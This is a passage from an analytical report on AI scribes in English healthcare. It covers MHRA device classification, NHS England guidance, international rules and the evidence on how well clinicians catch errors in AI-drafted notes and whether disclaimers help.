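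Under risk management, the letter lists "privacy, consent, information quality and automation bias" for organisations to consider. A board that has received the letter could hardly claim that automation bias was unforeseeable. However, a board could probably comply by adding one line to a risk register. Organisations do not have to show that clinicians have time to read drafts, or measure whether they read them.

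Contracts are expected to give an organisation the right to monitor and audit the product and to manage changes in what it does, including when the supplier updates the AI model. These rights address faults that individual users could not fix at the source, however careful they were, such as a software release that starts dropping allergies from every note.

NHS England also says in the letter that national support will start in outpatient clinics, where scribes can help create capacity for more appointments. It already promotes a study it sponsored in which appointments were 8.2% shorter with scribes and A&E departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift. Time used for extra patients can't be used to read drafts, which is the pressure Anderson and colleagues worried about. A board following the whole letter has to decide how much of the saved time to use for checking, and NHS England doesn't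 suggest a figure.

### Where the MHRA draws the line

Medical device manufacturers have legal duties that other software companies don't, so it matters whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) uses nine hypothetical products to explain where the boundary lies in Great Britain, and five of them are enough to show how it works.

| Product in the MHRA's example | What happens to the output | Medical device? |
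|---|---|---|
| Scribe that summarises a consultation (example 2) | Clinician reviews and edits it before saving | No |
| Tool that drafts a discharge summary or letter from transcripts and the patient record (example 5) | Clinician reviews and edits it | No |
| Scribe with an option for "generated insights", which suggest diagnoses or treatments (example 6) | Clinician reviews it, with an on-screen warning about the insights | Yes |
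| The same scribe as in example 2, advertised as guiding diagnosis and improving outcomes (example 7) | Clinician reviews and edits it | Yes |
| Agent that saves transcripts to the record, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them (example 8) | Nobody reviews it | Yes |

The reasoning that keeps the summarising scribe out of device law goes roughly like this:

1. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment.
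2. The manufacturer's intention is what appears in the instructions, labelling and promotional material.
3. Documenting a consultation is an administrative purpose, even when the document is clinically useful.
4. The scribe is meant to add nothing beyond what the clinician and patient discussed, and a clinician reviews the summary before it enters the record.
5. So a scribe sold only for this has no medical purpose and is not a medical device.

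The reliance on what manufacturers intend comes from the UK's 2002 device regulations, so the MHRA couldn't have dropped it in a guidance document. Oddly, this gives the two products in example 7 a different legal status because of a sentence in an advert, even though their functions are identical. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) points out that vendors therefore have a reason to market their scribes as passive transcribers. The MHRA limits this by treating example 6 as a device despite the vendor's disclaimers, partly because the interface offers diagnoses. It also ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk. Vendors can't use modest wording to keep a diagnostic feature from being regulated as a device, but they can use it for a plain summariser, and the wording doesn't protect a patient whose allergy is left out of the notes.

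Whether documentation is merely administrative is more debatable. The MHRA compares a scribe to software that reproduces a medical text on screen. A doctor may use the text to reach a diagnosis, but the software's purpose is only to reproduce it. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians replies that scribes use generative AI to determine what is important enough to include, and calls them "inference machines". That description seems right, because a summary, unlike a copied page, leaves out most of the consultation, and omissions can do serious harm.

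A better comparison for the MHRA is software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. Such software also selects what to include, as a junior doctor does when writing a discharge letter, but few people would call the software a medical device. The college's point shows that "administrative" doesn't mean low-risk, but if all selection counted as decision support, device law would cover a great deal of ordinary office software.

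It is false that a scribe "adds nothing beyond what was discussed", as the invented neurological examination in Avant's collection shows. The MHRA accepts that generative AI is well known to hallucinate, but holds that unintended output does not in itself give a product a new intended purpose. It expects manufacturers to mitigate the risk through design. A scribe that invents a diagnosis by accident can therefore stay outside device law, while one whose maker offers diagnosis as a feature falls inside it.

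Clinician review appears in all five of the MHRA's examples of products that are not devices. The product in example 8 files transcripts and orders tests without review, but the MHRA's explanation rests mainly on its judgements about tests and treatment. None of the examples is a scribe that files its summaries unread and does nothing else. By the logic of the definition, such a product might also be administrative, although the MHRA consistently describes the exempt products as producing drafts for a clinician to review. A vendor that wants to remove the sign-off step would be wise to ask the MHRA first.

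### Does the review happen?

The MHRA describes review as part of how the product is meant to work, but classification doesn't depend on whether anybody does it. The scribe would still not be a medical device if every doctor in a hospital signed drafts unread. However, review is the main reason to think that a tool this error-prone is safe enough to leave outside the device rules, so its classification isn't reassuring when doctors skip review.

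There is evidence that review sometimes fails. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by the statutory patient watchdog Healthwatch England, draws on 44 accounts from the public and a commissioned YouGov poll of 4,039 adults. Several patients had noticed errors that the health professional had missed. One, who also worked in healthcare, found a misdiagnosis in a summary and had it corrected after staff described it as a typo.

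The Next Web describes further cases, drawing on a Guardian report of Healthwatch's warning. A test had found no demyelination, a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis, but the scribe dropped the word "null" and the patient was told the opposite. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The Next Web treats these as transcription slips and says no hallucinated fact misled anyone, which is a fair description of the missing "null" but hardly fits the Prozac instruction.

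The 44 people chose to write in, so their accounts can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make summaries more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes. The accounts also include only errors that a patient saw and recognised. A patient may spot a false "no known allergies" entry but probably won't notice a slightly wrong description of a heart murmur. The accounts do establish that a clinician can approve a note without catching an error in it.

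Patients can't serve as a dependable second check either. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments presumably had none, but some patients learned only afterwards that one had been used. In the same poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the content. Healthwatch wants regulators to set consistent standards for clinicians' duty to check summaries, including how to do it. The MHRA and NHS England have so far dealt mostly with who is responsible.

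### The objections, and the reply

According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates were dismayed because the ruling leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The doctor who was in the room may be best placed to check the note, but some errors aren't visible to anyone reading it. BMJ Group gives the example of lossy compression, in which the software discards sound it classifies as inessential before transcribing the rest. If this removes a patient's quiet "no", comparing the note with the transcript won't reveal the omission.

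The Royal College of Physicians is more worried about who is held responsible when a scribe omits something and a patient is harmed. It argues that more of the responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and trusts, whereas device regulation would have shared it with the manufacturer. It also warns that a scandal could lead to much stricter rules later. The college wants scribes that are fully integrated with patient records and help clinicians order the right tests, but it fears that the MHRA's approach will leave hospitals with a collection of tools that can't work together.

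The law already places considerable responsibility on clinicians and trusts. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, advises in *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues* that doctors are responsible for making sure AI scribe notes reflect the consultation and don't omit relevant information. NHS England warns trusts that they may be liable for AI errors even where a supplier was at fault, because they can't delegate their duty of care to patients.

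MHRA (2026) states that its guidance "does not change the law" and only sets out how existing rules apply. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) that regulation should be proportionate to risk and that a scribe shouldn't face the same requirements as an algorithm that reads scans. It describes the earlier treatment of scribes as medical devices as a cautious, interim position.

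According to the Royal College of Physicians, suppliers previously had to register their scribes with the MHRA as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, to join NHS England's registry. NHS England now asks for MHRA registration only where it applies, although the law hasn't changed. techUK says that trusts can still demand device status when they buy. A company whose scribe only summarises would presumably have to start making medical claims to meet that demand.

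Classing AI scribes as medical devices would probably not have led to most summarising tools being tested for safety and effectiveness before deployment, although The Next Web says it would have. Only devices in Class IIa and above need certification from an outside body, and the MHRA puts software that allows direct diagnosis in those classes. Manufacturers of Class I devices declare their own compliance. Even in Class I, though, device status legally requires manufacturers to keep monitoring the product in use and to report serious incidents to the MHRA. Without that duty, detecting harm depends more on hospital staff noticing and reporting it.

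The MHRA had set up an independent National Commission in September 2025 to advise on regulating AI in healthcare, and the joint letter presents the July guidance as reflecting the Commission's recommendation for a risk-proportionate approach. The Commission didn't publish its report until 10 September 2026, six weeks later. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission found that self-declared Class I status leaves regulators with a limited understanding of a product's risks and benefits, and that it recommended updating the definition of a medical device. So simply returning scribes to Class I would not have satisfied the Commission either.

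The Commission also wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's risk controls, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden once a product is in use. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection welcomes the Commission's recognition that clinicians risk becoming a "liability sink" and should not be held responsible for risks they can't realistically manage. The term fits a GP who must rely on memory to notice what an AI-generated note has left out.

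The main safety proposals in the MHRA's announcement of the report, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), are continuous monitoring of AI-enabled medical devices and a public source of information about their safety. It is not clear that either would apply to a documentation-only scribe unless the definition of a medical device changes. The government had not yet responded when the report came out.

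### A safety investigation

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety risks in England, opened an inquiry into scribes in August 2026. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that HSSIB did so because hospitals are adopting the tools faster than anyone understands the safety implications, and because national work has concentrated on efficiency. HSSIB also doubts that the routes for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents are mature enough to show emerging risks. If that is right, a low number of reported scribe incidents is weak evidence of safety. The July guidance relies on those same routes for products that aren't devices.

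The investigators will look at how scribes have contributed or could contribute to harm, and at how people understand accountability for them locally and nationally. They will focus mainly on acute hospital care for adults, not GP practices. HSSIB expects to publish in summer 2027, when many more clinics will have scribes if NHS England's programme goes to plan. HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that the investigation would take the Commission's recommendations into account.

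### Australia, the United States and the European Union

Australia's rules also place this duty on clinicians and explain in more detail how to carry it out. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) tells clinicians to review every scribe output for accuracy and quality, ideally as soon as the consultation ends, when omissions are easiest to spot. Clinicians should look for hallucinations, missing information, too much summarising, and bias related to the patient's characteristics. They should also label records that AI helped to create, report near misses, and keep notes on the scribe's performance for colleagues to discuss.

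The Australian safety commission also tells clinicians to understand and mitigate automation bias, which again leaves the problem to the people who have the bias. It differs from the MHRA on when a scribe counts as a medical device. A scribe that suggests a diagnosis or treatment nobody mentioned to the patient may need to go on Australia's register of medical devices, even if the maker never intended it to make such suggestions. On this reading, a hallucinated diagnosis could change the product's legal status, which would give the vendor more reason to prevent one. It is unclear how often the Australian regulator would act on a single stray suggestion.

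The United States has no single equivalent of the English guidance. JCOTS, a technology study commission of the Virginia legislature, describes clinician oversight of AI output as a safeguard that the health sector has long advocated, and some states have written versions of it into law. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes if they review all the records it creates to the standards of the state medical board. This condition applies to diagnostic use, so it is less clear that it covers a scribe that only writes up the visit. California instead requires a disclaimer when patients receive AI-written clinical messages that no clinician has reviewed.

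The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers governance, staff training, monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events, much like the letter to NHS boards. The guidance is voluntary, so hospitals don't lose accreditation for ignoring it.

The European Union goes furthest in making developers responsible for over-reliance. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and remain aware of automation bias. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that hospitals must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could reasonably include time, which would go beyond anything in the English letter. In a study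 they cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and their start date is not settled. Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026, but the Act as passed gave AI in medical devices until August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to no later than December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Hospitals should check the current dates before planning.

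For most scribes, the risk classification will matter more than the date. Medical software is generally high-risk under the Act if it is a device that needs certification from an outside body. A scribe that suggests diagnoses would probably be high-risk. Dennstädt and colleagues list diagnostic tools, decision support and patient triage as likely high-risk uses, and document indexing and translation among the lower-risk ones. A scribe that only drafts notes for review looks closer to the lower-risk group. If it belongs there, its maker has no duty under Article 14 to design against automation bias.

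## Clinician review and how often it catches errors

Rules in England, Australia and some US states rely on a clinician to read the draft and correct it. The worked example of the missing drug allergy assumed that clinicians catch 60% of such omissions before signing, and a hospital would find little evidence to replace that assumption with a measurement. Researchers have planted errors in drafts, compared drafts with signed notes, watched clinicians at work and asked them what they do, but most of these studies measure something close to the catch rate, not the rate itself. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) argues that review protects patients only if reviewers are competent at it and actually do it, and that published evidence covers neither condition. The second claim is slightly too strong, given the studies above.

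### Where a review can fail

When the draft note appears, the GP has to notice that it needs checking, recall the consultation, compare the note with that memory, spot anything missing, and correct the record. An error gets through if any of these steps fails.

Some errors are obvious to a clinician who reads the note. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues audited wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations. On one call, the clinician said aloud that they couldn't examine the patient, but the note still described the rash as an examination finding. A clinician could catch that error with little memory of the call. A wrong date or missing allergy is harder to spot from the note alone, so the clinician has to decide to check without seeing a reason to.

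Clinicians find it harder to recall a conversation the longer they wait to review the draft, and some delay may be unavoidable. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, point out that the draft may not exist until the conversation is over. Writing the note also used to help clinicians remember the conversation. Raka and colleagues cite the generation effect, the finding that people learn information better when they produce it than when they only review it.

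In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) evaluated a pilot in the English Midlands. One hospital clinician said that dictating a letter was a way to go back over the facts and call the patient to mind. A few users said that reading an AI summary later did not bring the consultation back as their own notes did. Introducing a scribe therefore removes some of the work that helps clinicians remember consultations, while the hospital still depends on their memory to catch errors.

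Comparing the draft with that memory takes time. *For the record* cites simulation work in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing. Long drafts add to that time. One GP in the Midlands pilot said it took five minutes to read what had happened at a patient's last consultation, compared with 20 seconds with the GP's own brief notes.

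Spotting omissions also depends on recall, and it is complicated by the fact that good notes repeat information. In the corrected notes that Fox's team built for the companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. A scribe can therefore drop a fact from one section and keep it in another. If the aspirin rash is in the history but the allergy section is blank, the GP may read the history, feel reassured and sign. A pharmacist who looks only at the allergy section won't see the rash.

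Even a reviewer who finds the errors can fail to remove them. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, from the newsletter rationals, describes a healthy man in his twenties in London who was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but a summary produced by an AI tool called Annie listed probable angina, type 2 diabetes, drugs with doses, and a hospital in "Health City". According to the NHS, a staff member who summarises records had spotted problems in the draft, got distracted, and saved the original version by mistake. The patient and a nurse found the entry at a routine blood test. The NHS called it a one-off human error. That may be right, but more careful reading would not have prevented it, whereas software that holds a flagged draft until someone changes it would have.

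### Tests with planted errors

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, physicians who reviewed without the source document caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, close to the pessimistic 30% in the allergy example.

The same paper cites a planted-error study by Biro's group in which physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, which presumably means plain factual mistakes. This doesn't fit well with the idea, which Biro and colleagues put forward elsewhere, that clinicians recognise an invented sentence more easily than a missing one. One explanation is that a plausible false statement doesn't look false. "Pain for three weeks" reads just as well as "pain for two weeks", and only someone who remembers the conversation can tell which is right. If so, reviewers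 easily catch only absurd errors, such as an examination over the telephone, and have to remember the conversation to catch most others, whether they add something or leave it out.

A clinician who held the consultation might do better than these reviewers because they remember it. But clinicians may read more carefully in a study than in a busy clinic. It's hard to say which effect matters more, so the rate in real clinics could be above or below a quarter to a third.

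Fox and colleagues describe a vendor's study that offers similar evidence. It compared AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. The vendor deliberately chose two methods of differing sensitivity, and some of the errors the automated reviewer flagged may have been trivial, so the gap doesn't show that clinicians missed three-quarters of the faulty notes. But some of it could well be due to errors that clinicians missed.

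In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and rated 356 of their own drafts on a form covering accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians found omissions in 18% of the rated notes, and that their own strict audit of other products found omissions in 15.4%. The notes were different, so the similar rates may be a coincidence, and the physicians may have picked bad drafts if they chose which ones to rate. Still, the result is encouraging because it suggests that clinicians who were in the room can see omissions when something prompts them to look. They would have signed the other 95% of drafts without the form, as in ordinary use.

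### Wrong advice about diagnosis

There is much more research on how clinicians respond to incorrect AI diagnostic advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with an AI suggestion beside each. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

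Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians correctly diagnosed 63% of a set of cases when working alone, but only 53% when given inaccurate AI advice. Explaining the advice may not help much. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

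These figures are only indirect evidence about documentation. Mammograms are ambiguous, so a radiologist could reasonably think the software has detected something they missed. A GP checking whether a patient mentioned a rash has no such reason to defer, because that is a matter of fact and the GP was there for the conversation. Clinicians should therefore be harder to mislead about notes than about diagnoses.

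However, the radiologist could look at the image again. A GP whose scribe keeps no recording or transcript can't listen to the consultation again, so having been present helps only while the GP remembers what was said. Participants in the diagnostic trials also made one judgement at a time, whereas a note contains dozens of statements and nobody points out the doubtful one. Whether clinicians over-rely more or less on drafted notes than on diagnostic advice is still unknown.

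*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes a study in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whatever its label, and this finding probably does apply to clinical documentation. A faulty draft from a junior colleague might mislead a consultant as much as one from an AI, so some of the harm may come from starting with somebody else's text.

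### What clinicians change in real drafts

Hospitals that store both the AI's draft and the signed note can see what clinicians changed. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) used such records from the University of California, Irvine, covering 71,173 note sections from 34,726 encounters with 241 clinicians, to examine where clinicians had replaced everyday words with clinical terms. These edits show that someone read the sentence, but not that anyone checked whether it was true.

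*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) is more relevant to safety. It covers hedging words such as "likely" or "possible". When clinicians rewrote passages, they added hedging more often than they removed it. This fits the complaint that drafts present a doctor's guess as a finding, and it suggests that some clinicians read closely enough to notice. But the analysis includes only rewritten passages, so it doesn't measure how many overconfident sentences clinicians left unchanged.

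Clinicians also seem willing to ignore AI text when doing so takes little effort. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted replies to patients' messages, and according to audit logs they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports low adoption in live pilots and a near-universal need for edits before sending. A doctor can type a two-line reply from scratch in the time it takes to fix a bad draft, but writing a full consultation note takes longer than fixing one, so the temptation to accept the draft is much stronger there. The New York software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that staff never answered, so low use doesn't always mean that someone read a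 draft and found fault with it.

The best British figures come from Oxford University Hospitals, which tried four AI scribes in inpatient and outpatient settings. HTN's *Oxford University Hospitals shares evaluation of ambient voice pilots* reports 126 edits for clinical accuracy, 43 for spelling or grammar and 24 for hallucinations across 398 uses. The hospital reported that 37.3% of logged outputs needed some editing for accuracy. Digital Health's *NHS pilot of AI scripting tech reduced admin time* (2026) instead gives 160 uses by 136 people, so the denominators are uncertain.

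According to HTN's figures, users removed a hallucination about once in every 17 uses. Examples included advice that nobody had given, an extra person in the room, and invented growth measurements and centiles, which show how a child's size compares with that of other children. Some of these removals probably prevented harm. In a survey after the pilot, 44.4% of users said they had seen at least one hallucination. The log can't show what share of errors users caught, because users made no edit when they missed an error.

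The hospital's public account was much more positive. Oxford University Hospitals' *Successful AVT pilot at OUH shows promising results for staff and patients* (2026) quotes the innovation team's director as saying that the records were consistently accurate and needed "only minor edits". But an invented growth centile could prompt a referral for a healthy child or hide a problem in an ill one. A board that read only the press statement would underestimate how much the clinicians' checking mattered.

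Cresswell's team interviewed 45 people and spent 16 hours observing 29 consultations, some without a scribe, in two general practices and two hospital clinics. At the end of a consultation, clinicians typically read and corrected the output, then pasted it into the record system if the scribe was not part of it. Many said they spent a lot of time between patients cutting padding and adding what the summary had missed, such as medication doses and parts of the history. So these clinicians caught omissions, which are supposed to be the hard errors to spot. Secretaries, who had not been in the room, also made some of the corrections.

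Editing offset the time that the scribe was supposed to save, some GPs gave up on it, and none of the participants supported a full roll-out of the integrated version at that stage. These early users were confident with technology and new to the tool, so they probably checked more carefully than people will after a year of use. The evaluation looked at how people worked and didn't count errors in the notes they signed.

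Some clinicians had also started to avoid errors by speaking their reasoning and findings aloud so that the scribe would pick them up, though one worry was that they sounded "like a parrot". This may prevent more omissions than reviewing the draft afterwards.

### What clinicians say they do

Self-reports cover more people, but clinicians probably overstate how much they check because they know they are supposed to. They also can't report errors they didn't notice.

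Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. They invited 315 people and analysed 126 replies. Fifty-six respondents used generative AI for documents at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT for referral letters and discharge summaries. On average, these users reported checking 70.3% of outputs line by line. Thirty-six of the 56 had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if it had entered the record uncorrected.

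If errors are spread evenly across documents and nobody corrects the documents that don't get a line-by-line check, a group like this can catch at most about 70% of errors. If its members also caught only a third of the errors in the documents they checked, the overall rate would be about 23%. The 70% and one-third figures come from very different settings, so the result is only an illustration, but it suggests that a 60% catch rate may be optimistic.

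Users who trusted the tools more checked less, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). Those who had encountered a serious error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, against 63.5% for those who had not. People who check more will also find more errors, so a survey taken at one point in time can't show whether a bad experience makes people more careful. Stoiacovici and colleagues also acknowledge that incomplete checking may be a sensible choice by experienced users to concentrate on the documents and passages most likely to be wrong. The study is an imperfect guide to scribes because people who paste notes into ChatGPT can check the output against those notes, while scribe users may have no notes of their own.

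British GPs who use scribes gave more varied answers. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey with 141 current users, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, 16% corrected a tenth or less. Some of the 16% may have better software or lower standards for style, and others may check less carefully. About half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor, but they may have missed major ones.

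*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Irvine, gives the most detailed account of why clinicians edit. It draws on interviews with 30 clinicians who used a scribe in outpatient care and were shown examples of real edits. Some of the errors they described were serious. One draft gave a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. Another included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy orders, which a nurse had come into the room to ask about. Both mistakes would have been obvious to the clinician in the room, but anyone who wasn't there could easily have believed them.

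Accuracy came up less often than several other reasons for editing. Seventeen of the 30 talked about protecting the accuracy of the record, while 26 talked about making notes more professional or quicker to read, 25 about adding detail their specialty needed, and 25 about meeting billing, legal or evidential requirements. For example, an oncologist might add a long list of risks to a consent discussion because the billing rules require it, and a neurosurgeon might record the weeks of physiotherapy that an insurer wants to see before approving an operation.

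This also complicates the finding about hedging. A rheumatologist might write "low suspicion for lupus" because the diagnosis is uncertain, but one of the clinicians described that wording as legal protection in case the disease turned up later. An edit that adds uncertainty may correct the AI or protect the doctor, and the text alone doesn't show which. A high edit rate therefore doesn't reliably mean that clinicians are catching a high share of errors.

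The clinicians in this study were probably better reviewers than average. Most had used the scribe for more than 50 encounters and had volunteered for a 45-minute interview, and two appear to have been co-authors. Guo and colleagues recommend a standard checklist for clinicians' reviews, which implies that even these users had been deciding for themselves what to check.

There is no good evidence on how well junior doctors catch errors in drafts. Raka and colleagues found no study that had measured the accuracy of the notes residents sign. They cite a large American comparison in which clinicians who adopted scribes saved an average of 13 minutes in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled patients, while resident physicians saved 94 minutes. Residents spend longer on notes, so they have more time to save, but they also have less experience judging whether a draft makes clinical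 sense. Some of the 94 minutes may be time that a careful reviewer would have spent checking.

### Errors that patients found

Some errors are found only when the patient reads the record, as happened with the misdiagnosis that staff first described as a typo. Another patient, who has a communication disability, told Healthwatch England that the AI-generated notes on the NHS app did not match what they remembered or had meant to say. They also said that GPs were unaware of their needs or unwilling to meet them. A clinician who misunderstands a patient during the consultation probably won't notice the same misunderstanding in the draft.

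Besides the clinician, only the patient is reliably present at the consultation, so patients can catch errors that a colleague or an auditor without the recording can't. But many patients will never see the note. Not all patients' accounts are critical, and one patient noticed that a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones.

### How fragile is the safeguard?

Preston and colleagues call clinician oversight "a fragile safeguard". They argue that making someone responsible for an error does not give them the means to find it. Since hospitals buy scribes to save time, slow and careful checking can start to look like a fault in the workflow. Preston and colleagues accept that review may succeed in many cases, but they object to treating it as dependable when its success varies with the reviewer's time, information and experience. Their article is a commentary, and some of its evidence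 comes from diagnosis and medical imaging, so those results may not apply to clinical documentation.

Clinicians do correct drafts, as the work in Oxford, Irvine and the Midlands shows, and review can work very well when errors are visible on the page. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, speech-recognition errors are mostly wrong words, which often make a sentence look odd, and the software doesn't decide what to leave out. The result is therefore little evidence that clinicians would notice an allergy missing from a smooth summary written by an AI scribe.

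Clinician-written notes also contain errors. When Fox's team compared 98 of them from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy. The British notes averaged 10.7 each and the American ones 7.1. Missing facts made up more than half of the discrepancies in the British set, and some notes recorded a doctor's guess as a diagnosis, as AI scribes also do. The standard was strict, and a good short note omits many details on purpose. Even so, a perfect note is the wrong benchmark for a signed AI note.

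This is a good argument about whether to use scribes, but it is less help to a hospital deciding how far to rely on review, because the errors differ somewhat. A GP who leaves something out of their own note has often judged that it doesn't matter, whereas no clinician has made that judgement about a scribe's omission unless the GP notices it. A fair comparison would check both clinician-typed notes and AI drafts that clinicians had reviewed and signed against recordings from ordinary clinics.

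On the present evidence, clinician review seems to be a fragile safeguard, though it has some value. Clinicians catch some alarming errors, and they probably catch more when they know the patient, have time and are prompted to look. The planted-error results are the closest we have to a measured catch rate, and they are much lower than most people would guess. A clinical safety officer with no local data should probably enter a catch rate of about 30% in the hazard log, and ask for an audit of signed notes against recordings before anyone raises that figure.

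## Disclaimers and warning labels

If clinicians catch only about 30% of the errors in AI drafts, a hospital will want them to catch more, and the cheapest thing it can add is a disclaimer under every note, such as "AI drafted this text, please check it". But people use the word "disclaimer" for at least four kinds of statement, which have different readers and would have to change different behaviour to work.

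| Disclaimer | Reader | What the reader would have to do differently | How the words might bring that about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on the review screen | The clinician about to sign | Compare the draft with memory and look for what is missing | By interrupting the habit of accepting drafts |
| Statement left in the signed note | Later clinicians, coders and lawyers | Doubt an entry and ask the author or patient before acting on it | By giving the reader a reason to doubt |
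| Notice to the patient | The patient | Agree to the recording or refuse it, question a message, ask for a person | By making the use of AI known, with someone to contact |
| Manufacturer's statement that the product is not for diagnosis | Hospitals, clinicians and regulators | Use the tool only to write up the visit | By setting a limit on the intended use |

Only the warning on the review screen is likely to raise the catch rate directly, because it is the only one clinicians see while checking the draft.

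### "Not for diagnosis"

A manufacturer might state that its scribe isn't for diagnosis to stop clinicians from treating a summary as advice, to keep the product from being regulated as a medical device, or both. The first purpose depends on clinicians reading the instructions, which busy people seldom do.

The MHRA doesn't accept a general disclaimer as evidence that a product isn't a medical device if the manufacturer makes or implies a medical claim elsewhere, including on websites, in sales presentations and in online adverts. A disclaimer can still be useful to a manufacturer whose marketing matches it, since a hospital can see from it what the product is designed to do.

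The MHRA also calls warnings "the lowest level of risk reduction", in line with the hierarchy of controls, and wants manufacturers to consider them last. This applies to risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse too, and a tired clinician signing a draft unread is clearly foreseeable. However, the guidance covers only medical devices. The maker of a plain summarising scribe could probably put a one-line warning under each draft and do nothing else without breaking a device rule, though it should still explain in its safety case why it did no more.

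### Do people read differently after a warning?

No published study seems to have compared clinicians reviewing AI-drafted notes with and without a warning. The closest evidence is an experiment on chatbot advice that Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) report in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They recruited 400 American crowdworkers, who each answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers chose the advice so that people would see bad advice about as often as good.

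One group of about 100 people saw plain advice. Another group of 100 saw advice that always ended with a reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might not know their full situation. The researchers then looked at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Measure | Plain advice | With disclaimer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: kept own answer when the advice was wrong | 44% | 56% | 0.05 |
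| Logic: switched when the advice was right | 66% | 71% | 0.2 |
| Jars: did not simply adopt an estimate no better than their own | 68% | 79% | 0.02 |
| Jars: adopted a better estimate outright | 47% | 39% | 0.2 |

People who saw plain advice followed good advice 1.17 times as often as bad advice, while people who saw the disclaimer did so 1.62 times as often (p = 0.04, the probability of a difference at least this large if the disclaimer had no effect). The disclaimer probably made people somewhat less willing to accept bad advice, and on the logic questions it doesn't seem to have put them off good advice. Bo and colleagues treat the disclaimer as the one clear success among the three interventions they tested.

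This success is fragile. It was the only significant result among 12 comparisons of that ratio, which covered three interventions, the logic task and three ways of scoring the jars. One significant result in 12 is not far from what chance would produce. The disclaimer also made no detectable difference to how many questions people finally got right.

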